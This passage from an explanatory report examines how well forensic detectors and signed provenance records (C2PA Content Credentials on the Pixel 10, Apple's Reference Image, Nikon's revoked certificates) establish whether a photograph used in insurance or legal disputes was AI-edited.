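However, what it learns is largely specific to the generator. After retraining only on object edits from FLUX.1, MMFusion scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on new object edits from the three versions of that model. It scored 0.20 on object edits from SDXL and 0.10 on those from Stable Diffusion 2. An examiner usually doesn't know which tool someone used, and the tool may be newer than any in the training data.

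Retraining on object edits alone also made the bias toward objects worse. In one example, a picture contained a tennis racket and a sign in the background. A retrained TruFor located the racket fairly well when the generator had replaced it, but also marked the racket when the generator had changed the sign instead. In a dispute, an examiner relying on this result would look at the wrong part of the photograph. Adding random rectangles to the training data reduced this bias.

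In the benchmark, the programs located individual edits slightly more easily when the edits scored higher for visual quality. The quality scores did not explain why some generators' edits were harder to locate than others.

### Ordinary processing weakens the traces

CAT-Net's high scores come from files that were not compressed again after the edit. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of TGIF2, also reports results for spliced edits saved as JPEGs at a quality of 80 out of 100. On edits from Stable Diffusion 2, CAT-Net's score fell from 0.87 to 0.05 and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32.

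Messaging apps and social media sites routinely recompress pictures, so recompression affects a large share of the photographs that reach insurers and courts. An examiner should ask for the file straight from the phone or editing program, and a lawyer should be cautious when a test finds no edits in a copy sent through a chat.

CAT-Net's results may also depend on how a laboratory prepares its files. In *DinoLizer*, Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025) ran it on what appear to be the same spliced test pictures from *TGIF* and got an F1 of only 0.23. Their result for TruFor, 0.80, was close to the original one. They don't discuss the CAT-Net discrepancy, which could come from a difference in how the two teams saved or loaded the pictures.

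AI upscaling does similar damage. An upscaler enlarges a picture and replaces the fine detail that forensic software needs with plausible generated detail. Mareen and colleagues enlarged the spliced edits fourfold with a popular upscaler and shrank them back to their original size. CAT-Net's score fell from 0.87 to 0.07 and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Enlarging the pictures without AI lowered CAT-Net's score only to 0.73. People use upscalers for innocent reasons, such as making a blurry photograph clearer for an insurer, so missing traces don't prove bad intent.

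### What whole-image detectors learn

Mareen and colleagues also tested 17 synthetic image detectors on the fully regenerated edits. They measured the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real picture, so guessing gives 0.5. Eleven of the detectors scored above 0.8 on at least one of the two Stable Diffusion models, but only four of those stayed above 0.8 on every version of FLUX.1. The best, PatchCraft, averaged 0.95. But in the 2024 tests, JPEG compression at quality 80 had lowered its score on Stable Diffusion 2 from 0.98 to 0.66.

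The other benchmark examines what the detectors respond to, which these scores don't show. Nebioglu and colleagues prepared 30,000 photographs in three versions: the original, a fully regenerated edit, and a spliced edit with the same generated content. If a detector recognized that content, it should do about equally well on both edits.

| Detector | Accuracy with fully regenerated edits | Accuracy with spliced edits |
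|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |

Half the pictures in each test were real, so guessing would score 50%. Photoshop's Generative Fill also produces spliced versions, and Corvi2023 scored only 58.1% on its output.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one ingredient at a time. Here is how often Corvi2023 called each kind of picture fake:

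| Picture | Contains generated content | Background went through the autoencoder | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph, encoded and decoded | No | Yes | 91% |
| Regenerated edit with the real object put back | No | Yes | 88% |
| Fully regenerated edit | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Spliced edit | Yes | No | 11% |

Corvi2023 responded almost entirely to the autoencoder's effect on the background, and it hardly mattered whether the picture contained anything invented. The same was true of most of the other detectors the researchers examined this way, including both commercial services.

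The second row matters as much as the last for evidence. A photograph whose contents nobody has changed can still look fake to such a detector if it has passed through an autoencoder, as it might in an AI tool that only adjusts colors. A high score is therefore evidence that a model processed the picture, but not that the dent is false.

B-Free seems to be an exception, since it was designed to avoid such shortcuts. But its 81.1% covers both large and small edits, and it did much worse on the small ones. The mask covered at most a fifth of the image in 76% of the pictures, and B-Free scored 56% on spliced edits of that size. A fake dent or a removed sign would usually be that small.

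Nebioglu and colleagues also trained detectors on spliced edits, and the best reached 75.3%. In another experiment, a detector trained on equal numbers of spliced and regenerated edits reached 68.1% on spliced edits, but only 57.8% on those made with FLUX.1, which was not in its training data. Training on ten times as much data added about 7.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that detectors need a different design, such as one that judges each patch of a picture separately.

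### Ten thousand claim photographs

An insurer that screens photographs automatically also has to consider how rare edited ones are. Suppose it receives 10,000 claim photographs and 100 of them contain a spliced edit. Hive Moderation caught 10.2% of the spliced edits in the test by Nebioglu and colleagues. When it called a picture fake, it was right 94.4% of the time. With equal numbers of real and edited pictures, its false alarm rate f must satisfy:

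0.102 / (0.102 + f) = 0.944

This gives f = 0.006, or 0.6%. The same calculation for fully regenerated edits, of which the service caught 83.4%, gives nearly the same false alarm rate. For the insurer, the results would be:

| | If the 100 edits are spliced | If they are fully regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs caught | 10 | 83 |
| Edited photographs missed | 90 | 17 |
| Genuine photographs flagged | 59 | 59 |
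| Share of flagged photographs that are edited | About 1 in 7 | About 6 in 10 |

In the test, 94% of the pictures the detector flagged had been edited. Among the insurer's photographs, with spliced edits, only about one in seven flagged pictures has been. The detector performs as well as before, but the insurer has 99 genuine photographs for every edited one, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

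A clean result is even less informative. Of the 9,931 photographs that the service would pass, 90 are edited, or 0.9%, compared with 1% of all the photographs before screening.

The service could still help the insurer decide which claims to inspect first. Inspecting the 69 flagged claims would uncover ten edited photographs, while inspecting 69 claims at random would uncover fewer than one on average. But if the insurer rejected the 69 flagged claims without inspecting them, it would be accusing 59 honest customers.

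These figures are rough. The researchers tested each commercial service on only 1,000 images, so the false alarm rate is based on a handful of mistakes. The test pictures showed faces, streets and rooms, not damaged goods. We also don't know what share of the insurer's photographs are edited. If it were 5% instead of 1%, nearly half the flagged photographs would be edited.

### Whether two methods are better than one

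Localization software compares areas of a picture with each other, so it needs a background that still has its camera traces. It works on splicing, which preserves those traces, and fails on regeneration, which replaces them. A whole-image detector looks for a generator's traces across the picture and finds them most easily when the background has lost its camera traces, so it works on regenerated pictures and fails on spliced ones.

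*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. The researchers trained whole-image detectors on wholly generated pictures and tested them on 337,272 inpainted ones. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.71 on edits confined to the mask and only 0.60 on full regeneration. The size of the edits probably explains the apparent contradiction, since an edit that fills half the picture gives even a whole-image detector plenty of generated content to respond to. Masks averaged 56% of the picture for four of the generators, including older ones such as LaMa, but only 5.5% for Firefly and FLUX.1.

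Their results for small edits agree with the other tests. All three of their detectors were close to guessing when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and they scored 0.52 or 0.53 on TGIF2. JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered the best detector's overall score only from 0.68 to 0.66. The researchers had included heavily compressed pictures in its training, so vulnerability to compression depends partly on training.

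An examiner can run both kinds of software and investigate any photograph that either one flags. This catches more edits than either method alone, but it also combines their false alarms. If a localization program wrongly marked 1% of genuine photographs, the insurer would have up to 99 more honest customers to check. TGIF2 doesn't give this false-alarm rate for CAT-Net or TruFor, so its results don't show whether combining the methods would be worthwhile.

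Combining them also may not show the examiner what was edited. The driver needs evidence about the no-parking sign, but if only the whole-image detector reacts, the examiner has reason to think that a model processed the street photograph and can't say whether it removed the sign or only brightened the sky. Mareen and colleagues therefore called in 2024 for new software that draws on both methods. Building it is harder than running two existing programs side by side.

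### Newer software for regenerated pictures

*DiffusionPrint*, from April 2026, replaces TruFor's camera-noise signal with a fingerprint of the generator. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos trained a network to compare small patches of pictures, 64 pixels a side:

1. They paired patches of real photographs with the same patches after an autoencoder had rebuilt them, and trained the network to treat both as authentic.
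2. They paired patches of AI-generated pictures with new versions that the same generator had painted in the same place, and trained the network to treat both as generated.
3. They trained it to separate the two groups, concentrating on authentic and generated patches that it found most alike.

The first step trains the network to ignore the changes the autoencoder makes to a genuine background, which caused errors in Corvi2023. With the new signal, TruFor's F1 on random rectangles rose from 0.46 to 0.74 for one version of FLUX.1, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The program also still marked genuine objects in some pictures.

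The fingerprint worked about as well on FLUX.1 when the researchers left that model out of the network's training. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the fingerprint generalizes to unfamiliar models, because the researchers had still trained the rest of the localization program on TGIF2's regenerated edits, which include FLUX.1.

More varied training data may help even more than *DiffusionPrint*. On the same random rectangles, *DiffusionPrint* raised MMFusion's score from 0.50 to 0.73, whereas Mareen and colleagues reached 0.87 just by including random rectangles in the training. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos deliberately left them out to test the program on unfamiliar masks. They leave for later work a program that combines their fingerprint with camera noise to handle both spliced and regenerated edits.

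Most localization software learns to sort areas of a picture into real and inpainted. If a model has regenerated the whole picture, the software has to learn to accept the background as real, although it carries the same autoencoder traces as the edit. In *DinoLizer*, Doi and colleagues added a third category for areas that a model has rebuilt without changing their content. This raised the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.64.

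They compared it with TruFor on a new set of 12,704 edited pictures, which includes edits by the instruction-based models FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit:

| Test pictures | *DinoLizer* | TruFor |
|---|---|---|
| New set, spliced | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| New set, fully regenerated | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Spliced edits from *TGIF* | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Average of all nine test sets | 0.64 | 0.41 |

*DinoLizer* is a clear improvement for regenerated pictures. Its scores stayed steady under heavy JPEG compression, but random noise lowered them noticeably. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.53 means that nearly half of what the program marks is genuine and that it misses nearly half of the edit. An examiner could use such a map to decide where to look more closely, but it would be poor proof that someone had changed a particular square of pavement.

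Other teams have since published new programs. *Order within Chaos* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for places where the generator has left too little variation in fine detail, and reports good results on generators that were not in its training data. *EDGER* (2026) searches a large photograph patch by patch for the borders of an edit, without shrinking it, so small edits aren't lost, but it covers only spliced pictures. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (2026) describes a program that makes a first map of the suspected area, then revises it in several steps, because forensic traces are often weak and more reliable in some parts of a picture than in others.

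Instruction-based editing is harder to study because it leaves no mask to check a program's output against. *PromptForge-350k* (2026) provides 354,258 image pairs with automatically drawn masks for training, and states that research on locating edits lags well behind the editing tools.

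## How the Pixel 10 records a photograph's edit history

Forensic software has to infer edits from traces in the picture, and saving the picture again as a JPEG can erase those traces. A phone can instead log each step as it happens and sign the log. In August 2025, Google described its Pixel 10 phones as the first to build Content Credentials into their built-in camera app, for pictures taken with or without AI. The record is a block of data stored in the file next to the pixels. Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 phones will narc on AI-edited images* called it a digital watermark, but unlike SynthID, it doesn't change the pixels.

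### Hashes and signatures

Signed records rely on hash functions, which examiners also use to check whether two files are identical. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into a code of 256 ones and zeros. If the value of one pixel in the street photograph changes from 140 to 141, about half of those digits change. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same code.

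If a photograph is protected only by a hash, a forger can remove the no-parking sign, compute the new code and write it over the old one. A digital signature prevents this. The signer produces it with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check it with the linked public key.

RSA, an older method, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 55, and the photograph's hash is 8. The signer uses the private key to compute the signature, 2. Anyone can check it by computing 2 × 2 × 2 and taking the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 8, the same as the hash. If a forger changes the photograph and its hash becomes 9, the old signature no longer matches, and the forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9. Trial and error soon finds 4, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and 64 − 55 = 9. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so the search is hopeless without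 the private key.

A valid signature shows only that someone with a particular private key signed the file. A certificate connects that key to a company or an app. A certification authority issues the certificate after checking the applicant, and viewing software accepts the certificate if the authority is on a list of trusted authorities.

### What a manifest contains

Each time a compatible camera or editor saves a photograph, it can add a signed entry, or manifest. Version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), sets out what goes into one. These are the main parts:

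- The binding is a hash of the image data, which ties the manifest to one exact version of the picture. The manifest usually sits inside the same file, so the hash has to skip it. Checking software must make sure that nobody has hidden other data in the skipped part.
- Ingredients are the files that went into this version, such as the photograph that someone opened or a logo that they placed on it.
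- Actions are the operations that the software performed.
- The type of source describes how the picture began, for example with a camera or with a generative model.
- The signature covers hashes of all these statements, so changing any of them breaks it.
- The time-stamp is a separately signed statement of when the signing took place.

Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, from May 2025, has more than two dozen predefined action names, including "c2pa.cropped", "c2pa.resized" and "c2pa.adjustedColor". C2PA says version 2.3 added more specific details about changes such as resizing, markup and redactions.

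For object removal, version 2.2 offers "c2pa.deleted", which means that areas of the content were deleted. A reader can't tell from the name alone that software filled the gap with invented detail. The similar-sounding "c2pa.removed" is for taking out a separate ingredient, such as a logo that someone had placed earlier. An app that replaces a man with invented pavement could also log "c2pa.edited", the general name for changes to the content, and add that it used generative AI. Software that can't specify what happened can log "c2pa.unknown".

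The name an app records for an edit can hide a serious change. The standard treats sharpening as an enhancement that doesn't alter a picture's meaning. When Auckland police used AI to sharpen their photograph of a stolen bass, the result had a false brand name on it. An app that logged this edit as "c2pa.enhanced" would have classed it as one that left the picture's meaning unchanged.

### One photograph and four manifests

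Suppose the owner of the hatchback takes the street photograph with a Pixel 10 at ten past four. That evening she crops it in Google Photos and saves it, then erases the no-parking sign and saves it again. The next morning she makes a smaller copy in another company's editor and emails it to her insurer. The table shows simplified versions of the four manifests. The hashes and times are invented. The actions follow the standard, so Google's apps may record some details differently.

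| | Capture | Crop | Removal of the sign | Smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed through | Pixel Camera | Google Photos | Google Photos | The other editor |
| Ingredient | None | The captured photo | The cropped photo | The photo without the sign |
| Actions | Created | Opened, cropped | Opened, edited | Opened, resized |
| Type of source | Camera, several frames merged | None needed | Edited with generative AI | None needed |
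| Hash of the image | 7c1e… | e90b… | 41d8… | c35a… |
| Time-stamp | 16:10 | 18:32 | 18:35 | 09:04 the next day |

Someone who opens the picture in Google Photos sees much less than this. The app's About panel has a "How this was made" section, which Google explains on a help page. After the capture, the section shows "Media captured with a camera" and the name of the company that signed the information. The crop adds "Edited with non-AI tools", and removing the sign adds "Edited with AI tools". After the last step, the list of companies starts with the maker of the other editor. If that editor had not recorded whether it used AI, the app could show "May have been edited by AI tools."

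The insurer would see the same lines if the owner had erased the passing man without changing the sign. The insurer therefore has a reason to ask what changed, but can't tell from the summary.

Only the last hash can be checked against the emailed picture, because the file no longer contains the earlier versions. But in the full record, the first manifest still contains the hash of the original capture. If the owner produces a file from her phone and calls it the original, an examiner can compute its hash and see whether it matches. Another photograph of the same street, taken on a day when a van was hiding the sign, would not match.

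If a photograph starts without Content Credentials, Google Photos creates a record when the user saves an AI edit, but not when the user only crops the picture. Someone could remove the sign with a tool that keeps no record, then brighten the sky with AI in Google Photos. The new record would show only the brightening.

### Marking the place and keeping the earlier picture

The standard allows software to record where it made a change. An action can refer to a region of interest, which can be a rectangle, circle or polygon, with a written description. For the missing sign, an app could store the corners of a rectangle and the words "object erased". Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.5*, the reference page for a software library for writing these records, lists such regions in the library's code for actions.

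This feature is optional, and the categories on Google's help page don't include a location. It also works better for spliced edits than for fully regenerated ones. If a model has redrawn the whole street, a rectangle around the sign would wrongly suggest that the license plate is untouched. Marking the entire picture would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the sign.

A manifest can also keep a small copy of the earlier picture, called a thumbnail. The standard recommends that software opening a photograph refer to the thumbnail in the photograph's own manifest, or make one if there is none. If the original is 4,032 pixels wide and the thumbnail is 512, a sign 300 pixels high would shrink to 38 pixels, which is enough to see that it was there. A digit on the license plate would shrink from 63 pixels to 8 and might be unreadable. A thumbnail is therefore much better for showing that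 an object was present than for identifying a car or showing a faint scratch.

Keeping the earlier picture creates a privacy problem, because people often edit photographs to hide something. An owner who erases a bank statement from a picture of a damaged desk may not want the file to keep a thumbnail that still shows it. The standard allows later software to redact a thumbnail and give a reason, such as the presence of personal information. It doesn't allow software to redact actions or the hash that binds the manifest to the picture. The owner could therefore hide the bank statement but not the fact that she had edited the photograph, as long as the record stayed attached.

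Even an intact list of actions may be incomplete. Software can mark its list as complete, but if it doesn't, the standard permits readers to assume that it performed other actions. The list doesn't have to follow the order of the edits, except that opening or creating the file must come first. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper that provenance, its term for this history, is not always complete.

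### How the phone protects its keys

If users could copy a private key out of a phone, they could sign any picture as a camera capture. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google tries to prevent this:

1. When the phone starts, its hardware begins a chain of checks that reaches up to the operating system.
2. The Titan M2, a security chip designed to resist tampering, creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
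3. The phone sends Google's certification authority evidence that the device is genuine, that a registered app requested the keys, and that the private key is in the chip. The evidence also shows how recent the phone's security updates are.
4. If everything is in order, the authority issues a certificate for the public key.
5. The camera app signs one photograph with the private key and never uses that key again.

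This design earned the Pixel Camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's certification program had defined at the time. The rating covers how well the signing process is protected, not whether the scene was staged. Lynch and Hanna also warn that the system depends on the app and the operating system having current security updates. In August 2026, Buchanan published *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, which includes an AI-generated picture that passes the check as an unedited Pixel Camera photo.

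The fifth step protects the photographer's anonymity by using a new key and certificate for each photograph. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could compare the public keys and find out that an anonymous photograph of a protest came from the same phone as a birthday picture posted under a real name. Google also does not ask for a user account when it issues certificates, and Lynch and Hanna write that it keeps no logs of data, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a person.

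Because of the same protection, a valid record shows that a genuine Pixel 10 took the photograph, but not which one. If the Airbnb host had submitted ten signed pictures, the signatures could not have shown whether one phone took them all. He could also have submitted someone else's signed photograph of another broken table, and the signature would still have been valid. Linking a photograph to a person requires a witness or the phone itself.

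### Signing the time without a connection

A certificate can expire before a legal dispute ends. Suppose the certificate for the hatchback photograph expires in June and the insurer checks the file in September. The checking software has to reject the signature unless the file has a trusted time-stamp from before the certificate expired, in which case it uses the time in the stamp and the signature remains valid.

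Most software gets its time-stamps from a server, which requires an internet connection. The Pixel 10 instead keeps a second clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the one the user can set. The phone synchronizes this clock when online and can then sign the time offline, as long as it stays switched on. However, Google Photos may not sign or maintain Content Credentials for edits made offline, according to its help page.

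A trusted timestamp helps with disputes about the order of events. If a driver photographs a dent in a car before renting it, changing the date displayed in Google Photos won't alter the signed timestamp. But the timestamp only shows when the photograph was signed. If someone photographs an old print of the car, the timestamp will give the time of the new photograph, even though the scene in the print is older.

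### Why Google records ordinary photos too

Many laws and companies have focused on labeling AI content. Lynch and Hanna argue that this can mislead people, because viewers who see labels on some AI pictures tend to assume that unlabeled ones were made without AI, which researchers call the implied truth effect. To avoid this, Google divides pictures by whether they come with verifiable proof of how they were made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI".

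This makes sense for evidence, because a missing AI label, like a missing watermark, proves little. A signed record of an ordinary capture supports an honest photographer, who would otherwise have to prove that no edit took place.

People may also make the same mistake in reverse and distrust any photograph without a record. Most existing photographs come from older phones, and an honest tenant with a five-year-old phone can't produce a signed picture of a stain on the wall. Google's approach works only if viewers treat a missing record as no evidence either way.

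### When the camera itself generates detail

Software has still processed a photograph labeled "Media captured with a camera". On a typical color sensor, each pixel records only red, green or blue light, and the camera estimates the other two values from neighboring pixels, a step called demosaicing. About two-thirds of the color values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates. Phones also merge several quick exposures to reduce noise and keep detail in bright and dark areas.

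C2PA takes most of its source types from a list by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. One type, computational capture, covers pictures that a camera merged from several frames, with or without non-generative AI. Another covers pictures edited with generative AI, including by inpainting or outpainting.

AI zoom blurs the boundary between them. The Pixel 10 Pro can zoom to 100 times, using a generative model at the higher settings. Its telephoto lens magnifies only five times, so at 100 times the phone enlarges the middle twentieth of the picture's width and height. That area contains one four-hundredth of the sensor's 48 million pixels, or about 120,000. If the finished photograph has 12 million pixels, the sensor supplied about one pixel for every hundred in it. The model generates much of the remaining detail from patterns it learned in training.

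A distant license plate could therefore look sharp because the model drew plausible digits. The photographer, who only zoomed in and pressed the shutter, may not realize this. Any wrong digits would be an error like the false logo on the Auckland guitar, but they would already be in the first saved picture, so comparing that picture with later edits would not reveal them.

Lynch and Hanna write that Pixel Camera attaches the standard's description for each capture mode. They don't give the one for AI zoom, and Google's help page gives the wording only for a default capture. The IPTC type for generative edits would fit AI zoom and would at least give an insurer reason to be careful, but it would put a slightly clearer picture of a roof in the same category as one with a missing sign. Owners can also avoid some of the processing by turning off the cameras' AI features, as Kellen explains in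 a guide published in October (*Google Pixel Cameras*, 2026).

### What a valid record proves

If the record of the hatchback photograph passes every check and nobody has defeated the security, the insurer can conclude that the picture hasn't changed since the last signature, that the original came from Pixel Camera on a genuine device, and that the apps named in the record logged the steps it lists.

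A recorded AI edit would help the driver in the parking dispute, because it is the kind of specific evidence he needed to ask for the original, which might show the sign. If the owner had only cropped the picture, the record would help her, because she could point to a history without any AI edit.

The record can't show that a scene was real, because a photograph of a staged scene gets a valid signature, and so can a photograph of a forged picture on a high-quality screen. The record also doesn't show why someone made an edit or whether the edit matters to the claim.

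A missing record also doesn't show that a copy has been altered. If a messaging app strips the record from the hatchback photograph, the dent in the copy is as real as before. An insurer that treated the copy as a forgery because it had no record would make the same mistake as one that trusted a detector's false alarm.

### Apple keeps a negative

Google's record describes the steps between two versions of a photograph, while Apple's new Reference Image feature preserves the earlier version itself. Apple (2026) introduced the feature in September with the iPhone 18 Pro, whose main camera sensor can sign the pixels it records. The user has to turn on Reference mode before taking the photograph.

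According to Gregory (2026), when a photograph is taken with Apple's "Reference Image" feature, the sensor signs its raw data before demosaicing, tone adjustment or compression. The phone's security chip signs accompanying information such as the zoom and exposure, and the phone stores everything as a "digital negative". If the user later wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result. The user then has a normal photograph, which can be edited freely, and a reference image of what the sensor recorded.

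This design is better for the parking dispute because the insurer could compare the two pictures and see the sign in one of them. With the Pixel's record, the insurer would know that an AI edit had taken place but might still have to ask for the original. However, this design requires the owner to have planned ahead and to be willing to share the reference image. People rarely expect a dispute when they photograph a parked car, whereas the Pixel records every JPEG automatically.

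Apple also handles time differently. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes the company as saying that its phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and gets another after the photograph. The photograph must have been taken between those two times. For a picture taken at 16:10, the limits might be 16:02 and 16:11. If the phone had been offline since the previous morning, the interval could be more than a day, which may be too wide to show whether a dent predates a rental.

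In a paper from its security team, Apple (2026) argues that a failure at any point in the editing chain of a C2PA system can compromise the history without the viewer being able to tell, and that the record can tie a picture to a device or person. The first objection is strong, because in the example with four manifests the insurer has to trust two Google apps and another company's editor. The privacy objection doesn't fit the Pixel 10 well, because its one-time keys were designed to prevent such tracing.

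Apple's system also relies partly on judgment. Apple uses a private AI model to check whether the raw data looks like the output of its sensors, and it can withdraw its approval from a single photograph or from everything a sensor has produced. Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify in its technical paper whether the model checks for photographs of screens.

### Which cameras and editors keep records

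By February 2026, more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, according to C2PA. That figure counts organizations, so it doesn't show what share of photographs carry a record. Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies that use the standard.

Dedicated cameras had built-in Content Credentials before the Pixel did. Leica released the first, the M11-P, in 2023. Sony's system covers still photographs but not video, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Sony also offers a check that the camera was pointed at a three-dimensional subject, since a signature can't detect a photograph of a flat screen. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that individual photographers can now buy a license for the service. That may suit a photojournalist, but few people would buy one in case they need a photograph for an insurance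 claim.

Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, attached Content Credentials only to pictures made or edited with its AI tools, so ordinary photographs have no record. Apple's Reference Image, a separate system, is limited to the iPhone 18 Pro models, with restrictions at launch in China and the European Union, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

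Google Photos adds to a photograph's existing edit record on both Android phones and iPhones, and Photoshop can also record its edits as Content Credentials. A record that begins on a Pixel can therefore continue in another company's software, if each program supports the standard and the user keeps recording switched on.

Support for reading the records is less consistent. When the Pixel 10 came out, Engadget reported that Google Images, Lens and Circle to Search supported them. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Google Messages followed in September 2026, but only on Android, where the recipient has to press and hold a picture and tap Info. The web version of Google Photos doesn't show Content Credentials. The mobile app supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard but can't read records stored separately online, so an insurer could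 get an error message for a photograph whose history is intact.

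## How edit records fail: Nikon's revoked certificates and stripped metadata

A signature on a photograph is weak evidence of where it came from if the camera will also sign pictures it didn't take. Nikon had this problem with the Z6 III, its first camera to support Content Credentials. Nikon added the feature in a software update on August 27, 2025, mainly for media organizations and creators who need a high level of trust. On September 4 it confirmed the fault and suspended the service.

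### A genuine signature on an AI picture

Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that his Z6 III would sign a picture from a camera that didn't support Content Credentials. Later that month he got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that image data from elsewhere could get into the camera, which then signed it as if the camera had taken the picture, so he didn't need to break the cryptography. A picture of the blue hatchback with a fake dent could have carried the same signature.

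Hardware checks like the Pixel 10's, the usual remedy for false records, protect against stolen keys and fake apps, but Horshack used a genuine camera with its own key. Apple's Reference Image comes closer to preventing false records because the sensor signs the raw data, although someone can still photograph a screen.

### What revocation does to honest photographs

Nikon's first notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), gave no details of the fault. Nikon said in a later email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the service's launch and its suspension. It said the credentials on pictures signed with those certificates were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

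An issuer that revokes a certificate withdraws its backing for the key. heise online's *Photo news* compares such certificates to those behind the lock symbol in a web browser, which issuers can also revoke.

Suppose a newspaper photographer used a Z6 III to photograph a flood on August 30. Her picture is still accurate and matches the hash in its record, but its signature is no longer trusted. Nikon could hardly have revoked the pug picture's signature and kept hers, because both were real signatures from real cameras. When a key is stolen on a known date, trusted time-stamps can separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it. The Nikon fault had existed since the launch, so there was no safe date. To prove her picture genuine, the photographer would have to rely on her raw file, other frames from the same shoot, or people who saw the flood.

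An invalid record may also be worse for her than no record. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock social media feed, first without edit histories and then with them. Participants trusted pictures less if the feed marked the history as incomplete or invalid, and some stopped believing truthful pictures. They mistook a problem with the record for a problem with the picture.

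### Tools that ignore a revocation

After the suspension, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Websites that check records also kept accepting the pug picture, because their software didn't look for revoked certificates unless someone turned that check on. When Horshack turned it on, his forged pictures failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn it on by default.

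In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested two checking tools on a Nikon-signed AI picture months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Adobe's tool accepted the signature and Verifieddit rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. An insurer could therefore get opposite answers about the same file, depending on which website an employee used.

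The standard makes the revocation check optional for privacy reasons. It only allows software to ask the issuer about one certificate at a time. Since the Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every photograph, each request could reveal which photograph someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer revocation lists, which the standard forbids. Software would download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, so the issuer would not learn which photograph prompted the check.

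Revocation lists can become large when every photograph has its own certificate. If Google had to revoke the certificates of a million phones with 1,000 photographs each, at 20 bytes per entry, the list would take up 20 gigabytes. Google could instead revoke a single higher-level certificate that authenticates all of them, but that would also remove the proof from any genuine photographs under it, as Nikon's decision did.

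### Changing the place and the time

Golaszewski and colleagues also found weaknesses that don't require a camera to sign anything false. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's GPS location outside the part of the file that the signature protects, so that users can remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. In the parking dispute, someone could use this to make it look as if the hatchback was photographed on another street.

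They also replaced the trusted time-stamp on a signed picture, and checking tools showed the new date with no sign of the change. The date matters in any dispute over whether a dent was there before a rental. Some records also expire. A picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot program passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

C2PA certifies products, but according to the researchers, its certification program relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine their code. They write in the full security study that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for legal evidence.

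That is good advice about a clean record, which a forger has good reason to fake. It is less convincing when the record counts against the person who hands it over. The owner of the hatchback, for example, would have no motive to invent an entry for an AI edit.

### Deleting the record from a Pixel photograph

Deleting an edit record is much easier than forging one. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) describes a test by Rita El Khoury on a Pixel 10 Pro. She took a photograph at 100 times zoom, and the phone marked it "Edited with AI tools" because it generates detail at that setting. She then used free software to remove the Content Credentials, leaving the date, time and camera details in place. Neither Google Photos nor the official Content Credentials website could then find any trace of AI.

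El Khoury tried to copy one picture's record onto another and failed. The hash in the record didn't match the second picture's pixels, so Google Photos flagged the information as missing, modified or unrecognized, and the website reported tampering. C2PA states in its security documentation that the design aims to expose tampering but doesn't protect against someone removing the whole record.

She suggests being suspicious of a file that names a Pixel 10 as its camera but has no Content Credentials. Their absence is a fair reason to ask questions, though an older editing program could also produce such a file if it copies the date and camera model but doesn't support Content Credentials.

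### What social media sites keep and show

Most lost records probably disappear unintentionally. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Several audits have tested what happens on social media, but they used wholly AI-generated pictures and videos, so their figures don't show how sites treat edited photographs. However, the sites look for the same kinds of record in both.

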